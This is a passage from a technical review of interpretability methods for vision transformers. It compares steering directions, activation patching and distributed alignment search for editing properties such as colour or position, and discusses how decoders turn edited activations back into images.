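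Savietto and colleagues swapped colours in 60 photographs and asked three models what colour the object was. Vectors from averages made the models name the new colour in 84.7% to 95.7% of cases, while vectors from a trained probe did so in 3.7% of cases in two of the models and 61.1% in the third. In a second task, replacing one coloured shape without affecting another, the vectors from averages worked in 78.1%, 75.3% and 35.9% of cases, and those from probes in at most 2%. The probe also had to learn which tokens to attend to, so its poor results don't directly apply to ridge regression.

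In *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026), the model predicts taxi routes and the edit changes the taxi's current intersection. The model chose the correct next move in 93.0% of cases when the edit used a difference of means, and in at most 59.0% when it used a probe direction. Success in these last two studies means a changed answer or move, so neither shows whether an edited picture would keep its other properties.

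### Correlated labels

Difference of means has the opposite weakness. Suppose now that u and v are at right angles, but a and b have equal variance and a correlation of 0.8 in the labelled images. When a is one unit higher, b is then 0.8 units higher on average. The difference of means points along u + 0.8v, so adding it raises b by 0.8 units for each unit it raises a. Unpenalised regression returns u alone, because u·h already equals a and any weight on v would make the prediction worse.

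The ridge penalty brings back part of the problem. If a and b each have a variance of 1 and λ is 0.5, ridge regression gives a direction of roughly 0.53u + 0.25v. Editing along it changes b by about 0.47 for each unit of change in a.

Fitting the activation h to all the labelled properties at once handles both overlapping directions and correlated labels. For two properties, the fit is h ≈ au + bv plus a constant, where a and b are the labels and u and v are the corresponding directions. It fails if a and b are perfectly correlated, because the images then can't show which part of the activation belongs to which property. If a and b are almost perfectly correlated, the estimates of u and v become very noisy.

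It is better to avoid the correlation when making the images. The dSprites dataset does this for simple shapes. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues, 2026) uses a driving simulator to make sets of images that are identical except for one concept, such as whether a pedestrian is present. No other property can then affect the difference of means.

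Clean labels don't guarantee that a direction exists. Theodoridis and colleagues trained probes on these images and found clear directions for whether an object was present, but no clear direction for which way it faced in any of the six models they tested. For some nearby objects, the orientation could still be read from the arrangement of the ViT's tokens.

### Moving the arm in LeWorldModel

The closest comparison to the white-square problem is in *A weekend trying to teleport objects in Yann LeCun's world model*, an informal blog post by orikabeli, who edited a small ViT on a laptop. The post hasn't been peer-reviewed, reports no repeated runs, and leaves out some details of the method.

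The network was LeWorldModel (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026), which was trained to predict how a scene changes after an action. Its encoder is a 12-layer ViT that turns each frame into a CLS token of 192 numbers, which a small projection then maps to the frame's code. A second transformer, the predictor, uses the codes of recent frames and an action to predict the next frame's code. Training does not involve generating pixels.

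An encoder could trivially solve this prediction task by giving every frame the same code. To prevent that, Maes and colleagues added a penalty called SIGReg, which pushes the codes towards a Gaussian distribution with equal spread in every direction. The blog's author expected this to produce clean steering directions.

*When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (2026) gives theoretical support for that hope. It proves that a closely related method recovers the variables behind the images, up to a rotation, when those variables are independent and Gaussian. The proof doesn't cover Push-T, the simulated task used here, in which a round arm, drawn as a blue dot, pushes a grey T-shaped block to a target position. The positions in Push-T aren't Gaussian because they have hard limits, and they aren't independent because the arm must be next to the block to push it.

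The author tested every edit on the same 10 frames, all with the arm and block near the centre. Five small networks, called readout heads, estimated the arm's position, the block's position and the block's angle from the encoder's output. Each head reached an R² of at least 0.984 on held-out frames. The author also used a separate image decoder to check that the edited scenes still looked coherent. The post gives no exact formula for selectivity.

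Ridge directions worked best. With them, the arm's position changed smoothly as the edit grew stronger, by 60 to 340 pixels, while difference of means levelled off at a selectivity of about 2. The largest shifts look suspicious because Push-T's simulator normally uses a scene 512 pixels wide, so an arm at the centre would leave the picture after about 256 pixels. Unless the author measured from one extreme to the other, the heads probably received codes unlike any in their training data.

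Ridge regression may have beaten difference of means because the labels are correlated. If frames with the arm on the left also tend to have the block on the left, difference of means moves both, and ridge regression can partly correct for that. The author instead suggests that ridge won because SIGReg evens out the spread of the codes. This seems less likely because, by the ridge formula, the two methods give the same direction when activations vary equally in every direction, so a more even spread should reduce ridge's advantage.

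Activation patching, which copied selected tokens from a donor frame, also moved the arm. At first it changed the block's angle too, which made the method seem useless. With donors whose block angle matched the original frame's, moving the arm left reached a selectivity of 5.49. This is a single result for one direction of movement, and the post doesn't report how much it varied across the 10 frames.

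Editing with a sparse autoencoder (SAE) failed. An SAE rewrites an activation as a sum of a few learned features. This one had 768 features and was trained on 15,000 activations. Of the five features most useful for predicting the block's vertical position, only two mainly tracked that property. The other three tracked the block's horizontal position or its distance from the arm, and removing the block features changed other properties more than the target property.

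Changing several features at once, editing single patches and using larger dictionaries didn't help either. The SAEs trained on patch tokens reproduced those tokens' activations with an R² of 0.97 to 0.99, so poor reconstruction doesn't explain their failure.

The author also repeated the edits at every layer of the encoder. A linear probe could read the block's horizontal position from the first layer with an R² of 0.73, against about 0.20 in an untrained network. Yet the edits' selectivity stayed near the level of random edits up to layer 9, then rose sharply at layer 10. The best layers for reading and editing coincided, unlike in an earlier study of a ViT that counts objects.

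The author guesses that SIGReg concentrates control near the projection at the end of the encoder. A simpler possibility, which doesn't involve SIGReg, is that after an early edit to the CLS token, later layers can still copy the old position back into it from unedited patch tokens. After an edit at layer 10, few layers remain to do this. The post doesn't specify which tokens each edit changed, so it's unclear which explanation is right. Repeating the layer sweep on a ViT trained without SIGReg would help.

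All these results concern only the encoder. The experiment left out the predictor, so it doesn't show whether the model would predict the right future for an arm in its new position.

### Why the block would not move alone

With every method, edits that shifted the block horizontally also shifted the arm by nearly as much. The author argues that the encoder never had to separate the two objects, because the training data contains no frames in which the block moves by itself, and that no edit to the trained model can separate them afterwards.

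The last step is too strong. Maes and colleagues found that linear probes on the code correlate at 0.974 with the arm's true location and at 0.986 with the block's. Unless the two locations are almost perfectly correlated in the data, the code must hold separate information about each, so some vector changes the linear reading for the block without changing the reading for the arm. The author fitted each ridge direction separately and doesn't report trying such a vector. It might still fail, as the probe-based edits of Brodjian and colleagues did, but the post's results don't rule out that it would work.

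The explanation also confuses movement with position. The encoder processes one frame at a time, so it can't detect whether the block moved alone. It can learn which arm positions and block positions occur together. Movement could still matter indirectly, because the encoder and the predictor are trained together on sequences of frames.

If the arm ranges more widely than the block, correlated positions could explain why the arm moved and the block didn't. Suppose, using made-up figures for illustration, that the positions correlate at 0.5 and the arm's position varies twice as much as the block's. Frames with the block one pixel further right then have the arm 0.5 × 2 = 1 pixel further right on average. Frames with the arm one pixel further right have the block only 0.5 ÷ 2 = 0.25 pixels further right on average. Difference of means would then have a selectivity of 4 for the arm and 1 for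 the block, counting only these two properties. The post doesn't give the correlation or the spreads, but anyone with the dataset could calculate them.

Some independent evidence suggests that the training data limits this model. *AnyGoal* (Nam, Mahajan et al., 2026) took LeWorldModel and other models trained on Push-T and tested them on new tasks that combine familiar positions and actions in unfamiliar ways. In one task, the arm has to reach a corner without touching the block. Models given the true positions planned at least as well on this task as on the original one, while models working from images did worse. This suggests that encoders handle unfamiliar combinations of arm and block badly, as the author's explanation requires. But the paper measured prediction and planning, and didn't edit any activations.

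An easy first test that leaves the encoder unchanged would be to render frames with the arm and block at independently chosen positions, encode them, and fit directions for all five properties together. If an edit then moved only the block, the encoder already represented the objects separately and the problem was in the original directions.

If it didn't, the next step would be to change the training data. The author proposes fine-tuning the encoder on frames with independently sampled positions. A controlled version would train three copies of LeWorldModel from scratch on equal amounts of data:

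- one on the original expert recordings
- one on clips that start with the arm and block at independent positions
- one on a mix of those clips and others in which the simulator slides the block without the arm.

LeWorldModel trains on four-frame clips, so restarting the simulator for each clip is feasible. In the second dataset, the block still moves only when the arm pushes it. If the block became steerable with that dataset, correlated positions would have been the obstacle. If it became steerable only with the third dataset, the author's literal claim about the block never moving alone would be right. If it could not be steered with any of the three, the cause would lie in the training objective, the architecture or the editing methods.

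Keeping the amount of data equal matters because extra variety might improve the encoder for unrelated reasons. In *Do-JEPA*, Resani and Shi (2026) used an even stricter control to test a new training objective. They ran a simulator twice from the same saved state with different actions and trained a LeWorldModel-type network to predict the difference between the outcomes. They trained a control network on exactly the same runs without comparing them. The new objective reduced the error in the predicted difference by 28.4% relative to that control, so the extra data alone can't account for the gain. The same design could test whether training on pairs of scenes that differ only in the block's position makes the block easier to move.

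## Exchanging one property between two images

A researcher can edit a property by copying its value from a donor image's activations into another image's activations, instead of fitting a steering direction to many labelled images. The donor image determines the size of the change, so there is no strength to tune. The hard part is copying one property without also copying others.

### Copying a whole token

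Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe activation patching for language models. The steps are the same for a ViT:

1. Run the network on the source image and save the activation of a chosen token at a chosen layer.
2. Run the network on the base image up to that layer, and replace the matching activation with the saved one.
3. Let the remaining layers run, and compare the output with the normal output for the base image.

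If the output moves towards the source image's output, the copied activation carries information that later layers use. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) call this copying an interchange intervention in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*.

Suppose the base image shows the white square and the source image shows a heart of the same size in the same place. Copying the heart's four tokens at the start of the network gives the later layers exactly what they would receive from the heart image. If the heart is also smaller or rotated, copying transfers that difference too, because it replaces the whole vector, so the LeWorldModel experiment needed donor frames with a matching block angle.

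At deeper layers, copying an object's tokens can also transfer too little. *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025) exchanged tokens between nearly identical charts in three models that answer questions about images. Exchanging the data points' tokens worked every time at the first layer of the vision encoder, but in deeper layers the information spread to other tokens.

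*The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found a similar effect for location. Copying only the tokens of two coloured squares did not reliably transfer their left-right order, but also copying the strips of background around them did. Background tokens can therefore hold some of the information about an object's location.

### Swapping part of a token

Geiger and colleagues developed distributed alignment search (DAS) to exchange only part of an activation between two inputs. DAS expresses both inputs' activations in a new set of coordinates, swaps some of those coordinates, and converts the result back.

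For example, suppose that a token has only two numbers. The network stores colour along the direction (0.6, 0.8), where red is 5 and blue is 0. It stores shape along (−0.8, 0.6), where a square is 5 and a circle is 0. This gives three tokens:

- red square: (−1, 7)
- blue square: (−4, 3)
- red circle: (3, 4)

The base image shows a red square and a blue square. The network's task is to classify the two objects as the same or different, and it outputs "different". A source image contains a red circle.

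Copying raw numbers from the circle's token to the blue square's token cannot change the colour alone. Copying the whole token produces a red circle, so the answer should stay "different". Copying only the first number gives (3, 3), which has a colour of 4.2 and a shape of −0.6 and is close to a red circle. Copying only the second gives (−4, 4), which is still close to a blue square.

In the rotated coordinates (colour, shape), the blue square is (0, 5) and the red circle is (5, 0). Replacing only the square's colour value with the circle's gives (5, 5). Rotating this back to the original coordinates gives (−1, 7), which is the red square's token, so the answer should become "same".

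Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025), in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, write the general operation as

h′ = Q⁻¹[(I − D)Qh(base) + DQh(source)]

Q is the rotation, I is again the identity matrix, and D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each coordinate to swap and a 0 for each one to keep. If D selects a single coordinate with direction v, the formula becomes

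h′ = h(base) + (v·h(source) − v·h(base))v

Unlike the projection swap that Savietto and colleagues used for colours, DAS copies the donor's own value along a learned direction.

A rotation can't fully separate two properties whose directions aren't at right angles. In the earlier example, property a lies along u = (1, 0) and property b along v = (0.6, 0.8). If both properties are 0 in the base and 1 in the source, a swap along u adds 1.6u instead of u, because v has a component of 0.6 along u. After rotations gave only approximate matches or failed in some of their networks, Grant and colleagues extended DAS to other invertible linear maps, which don't require right angles.

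### Learning the rotation

A researcher first writes a simple algorithm that the network might follow. In the example, the algorithm compares the two colours, compares the two shapes, and returns "same" only if both match. Changing one colour in this algorithm gives the answer the network should produce after a successful swap.

DAS then adjusts Q by gradient descent to make those answers more likely, while the network's own weights stay fixed. For N pairs of images, it minimises

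L = −(1/N) Σ log p(c | x, h′)

Here x is the base image, h′ is the edited activation, and c is the algorithm's answer. The loss is small when the network gives c a high probability. Unlike a probe, DAS achieves a low loss only if the later layers respond to the edit, so a direction that merely predicts colour is not enough.

In the original version, the researcher chooses k, the number of coordinates to swap. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark of interpretability methods, notes that it is then enough to learn k orthogonal vectors instead of the whole rotation. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced Boundless DAS, which also learns how many coordinates to swap.

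The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's. Geiger and colleagues tested DAS on a small network that classified whether two pairs of objects had the same relation (both pairs matched or neither did). The best learned swaps reached 100% accuracy, while a search over groups of individual neurons reached at most 60%.

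### Swapping colour and shape in a ViT

*Beyond the Doors of Perception* (Lepori, Tartaglini et al., 2024) applied DAS to ViTs that judge whether objects are the same. Each object had one of 16 shapes and one of 16 colours, and the images were 224 by 224 pixels with a white background. Each object lay inside one patch or a block of four patches, so the researchers knew which tokens covered it. Its position within those patches varied by a few pixels.

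In the discrimination task, an image contained two objects, and the answer was "same" only if both shape and colour matched. In the harder relational task, an image contained two pairs of objects, and the answer was "same" if the objects matched within both pairs or within neither.

They fine-tuned ViTs with five kinds of pretraining, and one with no pretraining, on 6,400 images per task. The table gives accuracy on new images. The last two columns are for separate models, fine-tuned on only 32 of the 256 combinations of shape and colour and tested on other combinations.

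| Pretraining | Images (millions) | Discrimination (%) | Relational (%) | Discrimination, unseen combinations (%) | Relational, unseen combinations (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 400 | 99.3 | 98.3 | 98.5 | 98.3 |
| DINOv2 | 142 | 99.5 | 98.2 | 98.5 | 94.7 |
| ImageNet labels | 14.2 | 97.5 | 89.3 | 95.7 | 84.0 |
| DINO | 1.28 | 95.6 | 87.7 | 94.7 | 85.2 |
| MAE | 1.28 | 98.0 | 93.4 | 94.9 | 85.3 |
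| None | 0 | 80.5 | 50.1 | 76.0 | 50.0 |

These figures measure how well the models did the task without edits. Guessing would score 50%, so the untrained ViT showed no ability on the relational task that could be analysed.

For the swaps, Lepori and colleagues built image pairs in which the correct answer depended on one property. To test colour, they used a base image whose two objects differed only in colour, such as a red square and a blue square, and a source image containing an object in the colour needed to make them match. The correct answer for both images was "different", so copying the source image's answer couldn't produce "same". They built shape pairs in the same way.

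The reverse test used two images that both had the answer "same" but differed in colour. Putting the source image's colour into one of the base image's two objects should change the answer to "different".

The "same" to "different" swaps are much easier to pass, because almost any damage to one object makes it differ from the other. If half of the swaps go in each direction, an edit that always ruins the object would score 50%. An overall score of 90% would require at least 80% of the "different" to "same" swaps to work.

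The harder swaps are a strict test of selectivity only if the donor also has a different shape. A red square donor would produce "same" even if the whole token were copied, but with a red circle, copying the shape as well as the colour would leave the answer "different". Lepori and colleagues specify the donor's colour in their written description, but not its shape.

They trained a separate swap for each property at each layer, using about 2,000 image pairs. A learned mask selected which rotated coordinates to exchange, and a penalty discouraged selecting many. In models where an object covered four patches, the same swap applied to all four tokens. During training, they shuffled the donor's tokens, so the top-right token of one object might supply the colour for the bottom-left token of the other. The swap could therefore succeed only if each of the four tokens held information about the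 whole object's colour or shape.

### Where the swaps worked

In CLIP's ViT, swaps of both colour and shape succeeded in the early layers, on both tasks. From layer 5 onwards, counting from 0, they did no better than chance. DINOv2 gave similar results, while the other models separated the two properties less clearly. Lepori and colleagues plot the success rates for each layer but don't list the exact values.

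The swaps probably stopped working because they changed the colour in one object's tokens after the network had started comparing the two objects. In the first six layers of CLIP's ViT, an object's tokens attended mostly to each other. Attention between the two objects then peaked at layer 6 on the discrimination task. In LeWorldModel, by contrast, late edits worked best.

A control experiment used the wrong object from the source image as the donor. If the swap copied something common to the whole source image, the control should have worked too, but its success rate stayed at or below chance. The useful information was therefore specific to a particular object.

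The relational task was less tightly controlled. In some pairs, the source image's own answer matched the one the swap should produce, so copying it would succeed about half the time. Lepori and colleagues suggest that this is why success stayed near 50% in the deeper layers.

The researchers then put new values into the colour or shape subspaces of both objects. If the objects differed only in colour, giving both the same new colour value should change the network's answer to "same". Sums of two stored values worked best, and averages worked somewhat. Values drawn separately for each coordinate rarely worked, and random ones never did. The network could compare some new colours and shapes, but only if they resembled familiar ones.

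The relational task also made it possible to edit the intermediate judgement of whether a pair matched. A linear probe decoded this judgement with near-perfect accuracy from layer 5 onwards. Adding the probe's direction for "different" to a matching pair's activations at layer 5 reliably changed the network's judgement. The same edit worked much less often in later layers, even though the probe was still accurate there.

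As with Savietto and colleagues' colour swaps, the evidence is a change in the model's answer rather than a picture. A colour swap might also enlarge an object or move it a few pixels without changing whether the objects count as the same. The study didn't try to swap location. The models had been fine-tuned to compare colours and shapes, so it is unclear how well the swaps would have worked on the original encoders.

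### Does separation help a model generalise?

Lepori and colleagues compared each model's swap success with its performance on familiar combinations of shape and colour, unseen combinations, and entirely new shapes and colours. Models with more successful swaps did better on all three. But this comparison included at most six models, and the two best were also pretrained on by far the most images. More pretraining could have improved both the swaps and the task performance.

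A training experiment gives stronger evidence. When ViTs were trained from scratch with an extra loss that encouraged shape and colour to occupy separate parts of each token, accuracy on unseen combinations in the discrimination task rose from 76.0% to 86.1%. A different loss, which encouraged attention first within objects and then between them, raised it to 92.3%, so explicitly separating the properties wasn't the only way to improve generalisation.

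On the relational task, neither loss alone raised accuracy on unseen combinations by more than about 4 percentage points. Together they raised it from 50.0% to 77.4%.

Separating colour from shape also didn't guarantee that a model would do well on realistic pictures. Without further fine-tuning, CLIP's ViT reached 93.9% accuracy on computer-generated scenes of objects on a table. DINOv2's ViT reached 48.0%, no better than guessing, although its colour and shape swaps had worked about as well as CLIP's.

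No one seems to have directly replicated these swaps, but later studies have used related edits in vision-language models. For instance, *Visual symbolic mechanisms* (2025) swapped only the key vectors, which attention uses to find an object, between two objects' tokens. This tested whether the model would report the other object's colour. *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* (2026) built colour pairs from photographs by changing an object's hue from red to blue while keeping its saturation, brightness and all other pixels the same. It paired each edit with a target question and a control question, which can reveal off-target changes that a single same-different answer would miss.

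### A swap that works for the wrong reason

DAS rewards any subspace that produces the intended answer, whether or not the network normally uses it. Makelov and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has three hidden units. For an input x, the units are (x, 0, x). The output is twice the second unit plus the third, so it equals x. Normally, the third unit carries the signal, the first has no effect, and the second is always zero.

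Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, so the hidden activations are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Copying the third unit changes the output from 1 to 5, as intended. But a swap along the direction halfway between the first two units gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is again 5 (2 × 2 + 1). The swap uses the difference in the first unit to activate the second, which never varies in normal use.

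They found a similar effect in GPT-2 Small, a language model, on sentences where the model must choose between two names. They used DAS to find a direction inside an MLP layer that reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%. After they removed the part of the direction that couldn't affect the layer's output, the reduction was only 13.5%. Copying the layer's whole hidden activation slightly strengthened the original preference.

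A direction in the residual stream passed the same kind of test. It reduced the preference by 140.7%, so on average the model came to prefer the other name. The reduction was still 127.5% after removing the part of the direction that the relevant attention heads couldn't read. Makelov and colleagues argue that the residual stream is less prone to the problem because every update to a token passes through it, so an earlier signal can't bypass the edit.

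DAS's developers, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), defend the method in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They object that the MLP direction changed the model's chosen name in at most 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything relevant, since successful uses of DAS often score far higher. Makelov and colleagues consider the effect meaningful for a single component, because several such components together could change the answer.

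Wu and colleagues also argue that the test can reject a good direction. In the three-unit network, they removed the ineffective part of the third unit's direction, and the swap then changed the output only from 1 to 1.8. They got this result because they left the remaining vector shorter than length one. With a vector of length one, as in Makelov and colleagues' patching formula, the output is 5. The suspicious direction also gives 5 under this version of the test, so the toy network doesn't show that the test can distinguish the good direction from the suspicious one.

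Their broader point still holds. Activations often vary along directions that later layers ignore, and a direction that the network uses may contain some of that variation. A swap isn't necessarily misleading just because part of the swapped direction has no effect. But *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that swapped activations can also be unlike natural ones and set off computations that the network doesn't normally perform.

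Lepori and colleagues followed the advice to edit the residual stream, and several of their results make it less likely that the subspace is purely artificial. The same search failed in CLIP's deeper layers and worked less well in the ViT without pretraining, although that model's poorer task performance also limited how well any swap could work.

The size of the search is still a concern, because a rotation of 768 numbers has 294,528 free angles and there are only about 2,000 training pairs. The rotation must therefore also work on new images. Geiger and colleagues found that DAS could partly control even an untrained network when its hidden layer was much larger than its input, but it could not control small untrained networks.

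Swaps can also fail in large trained models. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) used DAS to look for the digit carried from one column to the next in addition. On 64 new problem pairs, the best swaps produced the exact intended answer once in one model and eight times in another.

A more direct test of the colour subspace would measure how much it overlaps with the directions that CLIP's attention heads read when they compare the two objects. If the heads mostly read other directions, the swap may be changing the answer through a mechanism that the network doesn't normally use.

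## Turning edited activations back into pictures

An image decoder could show how an edit, such as Lepori and colleagues' colour swap, changes the whole picture, but each type of decoder adds its own errors.

### Small decoders

Researchers can train a decoder together with the encoder, as Sun and Yuan did for dSprites, or afterwards, with the encoder frozen. Joint training also changes the encoder, because it rewards activations that are easy to turn back into pictures. To study an existing ViT, researchers have to train only the decoder.

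Allakhverdov, Tarasov and colleagues did this for several encoders in *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis* (2025). Their decoder takes all the patch tokens from the last layer, processes them with four transformer blocks, and enlarges the result to a full image. They trained it on 115,000 photographs to minimise the squared difference between original and reconstructed pixels.

The main comparison was between SigLIP, which learns to match images with captions, and SigLIP2, which also learns to write captions and fill in hidden patches. SigLIP2 gave better reconstructions at all four image sizes. If an encoder has discarded a property, no decoder can recover it, and an edit to that property can't appear in the picture.

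They also edited colour. Swapping an image's red and blue channels twice restores the image, so they looked for a change to the tokens that also restores them when applied twice. They encoded images before and after the swap and fitted one matrix Q that maps each token to its counterpart, with QᵀQ = I and QQ = I. They report that such token changes produce predictable colour changes in the decoded image. Because Q applies to every token, this edit recolours the whole picture rather than one object.

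A decoder trained on squared pixel differences typically produces blurry images. Suppose that, given the tokens, the white square's left edge is equally likely to be at pixel 64 or pixel 68. If black is 0 and white is 1, drawing the four uncertain columns in either colour gives an average squared error of 0.5, while drawing them in mid-grey gives 0.25, so the decoder learns to draw a grey strip. After an edit, that strip could look like damage to the square's outline even if the edit was sound.

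This decoder also can't show the effect of an edit that only makes tokens longer or shorter, because Allakhverdov and colleagues scaled every token to length one before decoding, to suppress outliers.

### Representation autoencoders

A representation autoencoder (RAE) pairs a frozen encoder with a larger decoder that is also a ViT. Zheng, Ma and colleagues introduced the name in *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders* (2025) and trained decoders for DINOv2, SigLIP2 and MAE on ImageNet photographs. They built these decoders mainly for image generation, but the decoders can also turn edited tokens into images.

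RAE combines three training losses. The first measures pixel differences between the reconstruction and the original image. The second, LPIPS, compares the two images' features in a pretrained network. The third comes from a network that learns to distinguish reconstructions from real photographs. Blurry images score badly on the last two, so RAE pictures are sharp. Their typical error is plausible detail that the original image didn't contain.

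Two common scores treat this error differently. Reconstruction FID (rFID) compares the statistics of a whole set of reconstructions with those of the originals, and lower is better. It doesn't compare each picture with its own original. PSNR does, and for pixel values between 0 and 1 it is

PSNR = −10 log₁₀(mean squared error)

With DINOv2, the RAE reached an rFID of 0.49, better than the 0.62 of SD-VAE, a widely used image autoencoder. But *Improved Baselines with Representation Autoencoders* (Singh, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a PSNR of only 18.93 decibels for the original RAE, which corresponds to a typical pixel error of about 11% of the brightness range. The reconstructions look like real photographs but don't closely match the originals.

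Singh and colleagues improved the match by giving the decoder more of the encoder's layers. Their version, RAEv2, adds up the patch tokens from the last K layers:

x = z(L−K+1) + … + z(L)

Here z(ℓ) holds the patch tokens after layer ℓ, and L is the number of layers. The model is DINOv3-L, so L = 24. The last column below converts PSNR into a typical pixel error.

| Decoder input | rFID | PSNR (dB) | Typical pixel error |
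|---|---|---|---|
| Original RAE, last layer | 0.60 | 18.93 | 11% |
| RAEv2, last 7 layers | 0.29 | 22.57 | 7% |
| RAEv2, last 23 layers | 0.18 | 27.03 | 4% |
| RAEv2, last 23 layers, more training data | 0.16 | 29.13 | 3% |

The original RAE used a different encoder, DINOv2-B, but the change of encoder explains little of the gain, since summing only two layers of DINOv3-L gave 19.44 decibels.

Summing layers can mix edited activations with unedited ones. Suppose a researcher adds d to the patch tokens after layer 12 and later layers leave it in the residual stream. d then appears in 13 of the K = 23 terms, and the other ten still describe the unedited image. If the researcher edits after layer 24, only one term changes. The decoder could receive the square's old location from the early layers and its new one from the late layers, a combination that never occurred in training. The decoder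 that reconstructs photographs best may therefore be a poor choice for showing late edits.

Zheng and colleagues also added random noise to the tokens while training the decoder, to prepare it for the imperfect tokens that an image generator produces. Generated images improved, but rFID on ordinary reconstructions worsened from 0.49 to 0.57 because the noise removed fine detail. Edited tokens can also differ from anything the encoder produces, so this training should make the decoder less likely to turn them into bad images. It may also train the decoder to ignore edits that are small compared with the noise.

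An RAE discards the CLS token before decoding, so editing the final CLS token doesn't change the picture. Editing the CLS token at an earlier layer can change the picture only if later layers carry the edit into the patch tokens. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, instead find the patch tokens that most influence a feature of the CLS token and edit those.

### Diffusion models as decoders

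A diffusion model can also draw from activations, and some need no extra training because they already take an encoder's output as their input. Toker, Orgad and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Lens*, used this to study the text encoders of two image generators. Normally the diffusion model receives the encoder's last layer. Diffusion Lens gives it an earlier layer ℓ instead:

I = Diff(ln(h(ℓ)))

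Here h(ℓ) is the text encoder's activations after layer ℓ, ln is the encoder's own final normalisation, and I is the resulting image. The normalisation converts the activations to the form the diffusion model takes as input. A newly trained conversion could do this too, but it might add information that the activations don't contain.

Toker and colleagues generated images from every fourth layer, with four random starting points per prompt, and had people and GPT-4V answer questions about them. In the Deep Floyd generator, correct images appeared between layers 4 and 16 for a single object, between layers 16 and 20 for an object in a given colour, and only between layers 20 and 24 for two coloured objects. Images from earlier layers often contained the right objects and colours in the wrong combination.

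An object missing from the picture is weaker evidence about what a layer contains than an object that appears in it. The diffusion model was trained only on activations from the last layer, so an early layer may contain the object in a form the model can't use.

*Decoding Vision Transformers* (Takatsuki, Joseph and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to a ViT, the CLIP image encoder of the generator Kandinsky 2.2. CLIP computes its output from the CLS token, so this method can show edits that an RAE can't. On eight ImageNet photographs, images generated from the residual stream began to resemble the input at about layer 30 of 48.

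The method worked poorly for individual attention heads. Many heads gave similar pictures that didn't resemble the input. One likely reason is that the diffusion model is designed to take the sum of all the layers' contributions as input, and a single head's output is only one term in that sum.

Their Diffusion Steering Lens supplies the missing terms from another image:

1. Run the encoder on the photograph and save the chosen head's output, x.
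2. Run it on an image of random noise and save the outputs of all heads and MLPs. The chosen head's output is now x*.
3. Run the noise image again, but replace x* with x* + α(x − x*), where α is 100. Keep every later head and MLP at its saved output.
4. Give the encoder's output to the diffusion model, which draws a picture in 25 steps.

The residual stream is a sum, so before the final normalisation it equals r* + α(x − x*), where r* is its normal value for the noise image. The change can't affect the later layers' outputs, so the picture shows the head's direct contribution, which Diffusion Lens doesn't show. With this method, Takatsuki and colleagues found heads as early as layer 36 whose pictures resembled the input.

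A small α gave noisy pictures, and values above 10 gave stable ones. Normalisation probably explains this. It removes the vector's overall length, so once α(x − x*) is much larger than r*, raising α further changes little. The picture therefore shows what a head contributes but not how much, so a head with a tiny effect can produce as clear a picture as one with a large effect.

If the method works, removing a head whose picture resembles the input should change the encoder's output more than removing other heads. In tests, this was generally true for the Diffusion Steering Lens, though removing some such heads had little effect, perhaps because other heads compensated. The relationship was weaker for Diffusion Lens.

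In a second test, the researchers pasted an object, such as a flower, onto the photographs. They used a vision-language model to label each head's picture "yes" or "no" according to whether the object was the picture's main subject. Removing the "yes" heads moved CLIP's output back towards its output for the original photograph. Choosing heads this way worked almost as well as choosing them by measuring the effect of removing each one, and better than removing the same number of randomly chosen "no" heads from each layer.

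These results support using the pictures to find heads that matter. They don't show that the pictures' details are accurate, because both tests measured CLIP's output, not the position or size of anything drawn. Takatsuki and colleagues warn that the diffusion model can add artefacts and that the steering may alter what the activation represents.

### What the decoder itself contributes

A decoder that has learned what images usually look like can hide a failed edit. Suppose an edit is meant to move the white square, but the edited tokens encode two half-bright squares. A decoder trained only on pictures with one solid square may still draw one solid square, making the edit look successful.

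A weak decoder can produce a bad picture from a good edit, even if the ViT's own later layers would process the edited tokens normally. This may explain the fragments and stray pixels in Sun and Yuan's pictures.

Diffusion decoders probably add more invented detail than one-pass decoders do. Zheng and colleagues note that large pretrained diffusion decoders make reconstructions less faithful to the input. *The Domain Is a Residue* (2026) compares the two types on driving scenes, using the same DINOv2 features. The one-pass RAE decoder reached a PSNR of 20.14 decibels and a two-step diffusion decoder reached 18.21, even though the RAE decoder was trained on ImageNet and the diffusion decoder on street photographs. But PSNR penalises realistic texture that is slightly out of place, so the gap doesn't prove that the diffusion decoder drew wrong objects.

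One-pass decoders can also add details that their input doesn't specify. Singh and colleagues used RAEs in a model that predicts what a moving camera will see next. With the original RAE, the number of windows in view changed between consecutive frames, and summing the outputs of more layers reduced this flicker. The last layer's tokens may not specify the number of windows, although errors in the predicted tokens could also have contributed to the flicker.

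Diffusion decoders also add randomness, because they start each picture from random noise. Researchers should therefore decode the edited and unedited activations from the same starting noise, and repeat the comparison with several noise samples. They can also recover starting noise from the original image (DDIM inversion), but the picture may then keep details because of the noise rather than the activation.

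### Separating the edit from the decoder

The simplest check is to compare the edited picture with the decoder's reconstruction of the unedited activation, not with the original image. Suppose the white square is 32 pixels wide in the original image, but the decoder draws it 35 pixels wide both before and after the edit. Comparing the two reconstructions shows that the edit didn't change the square's width, whereas comparing the edited picture with the original image would suggest that the edit enlarged it by 3 pixels.

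This assumes that the decoder makes the same error in both places. With drawn images, a researcher can test that by also encoding and decoding the true target image. If the decoder draws the target badly from the target's activation, the edit didn't cause a similar fault in the edited picture. If it draws well from the target's activation but badly from the edited one, the decoder can draw the scene, and the problem comes from some difference between the two activations. That difference might still have no effect on the ViT's later layers.

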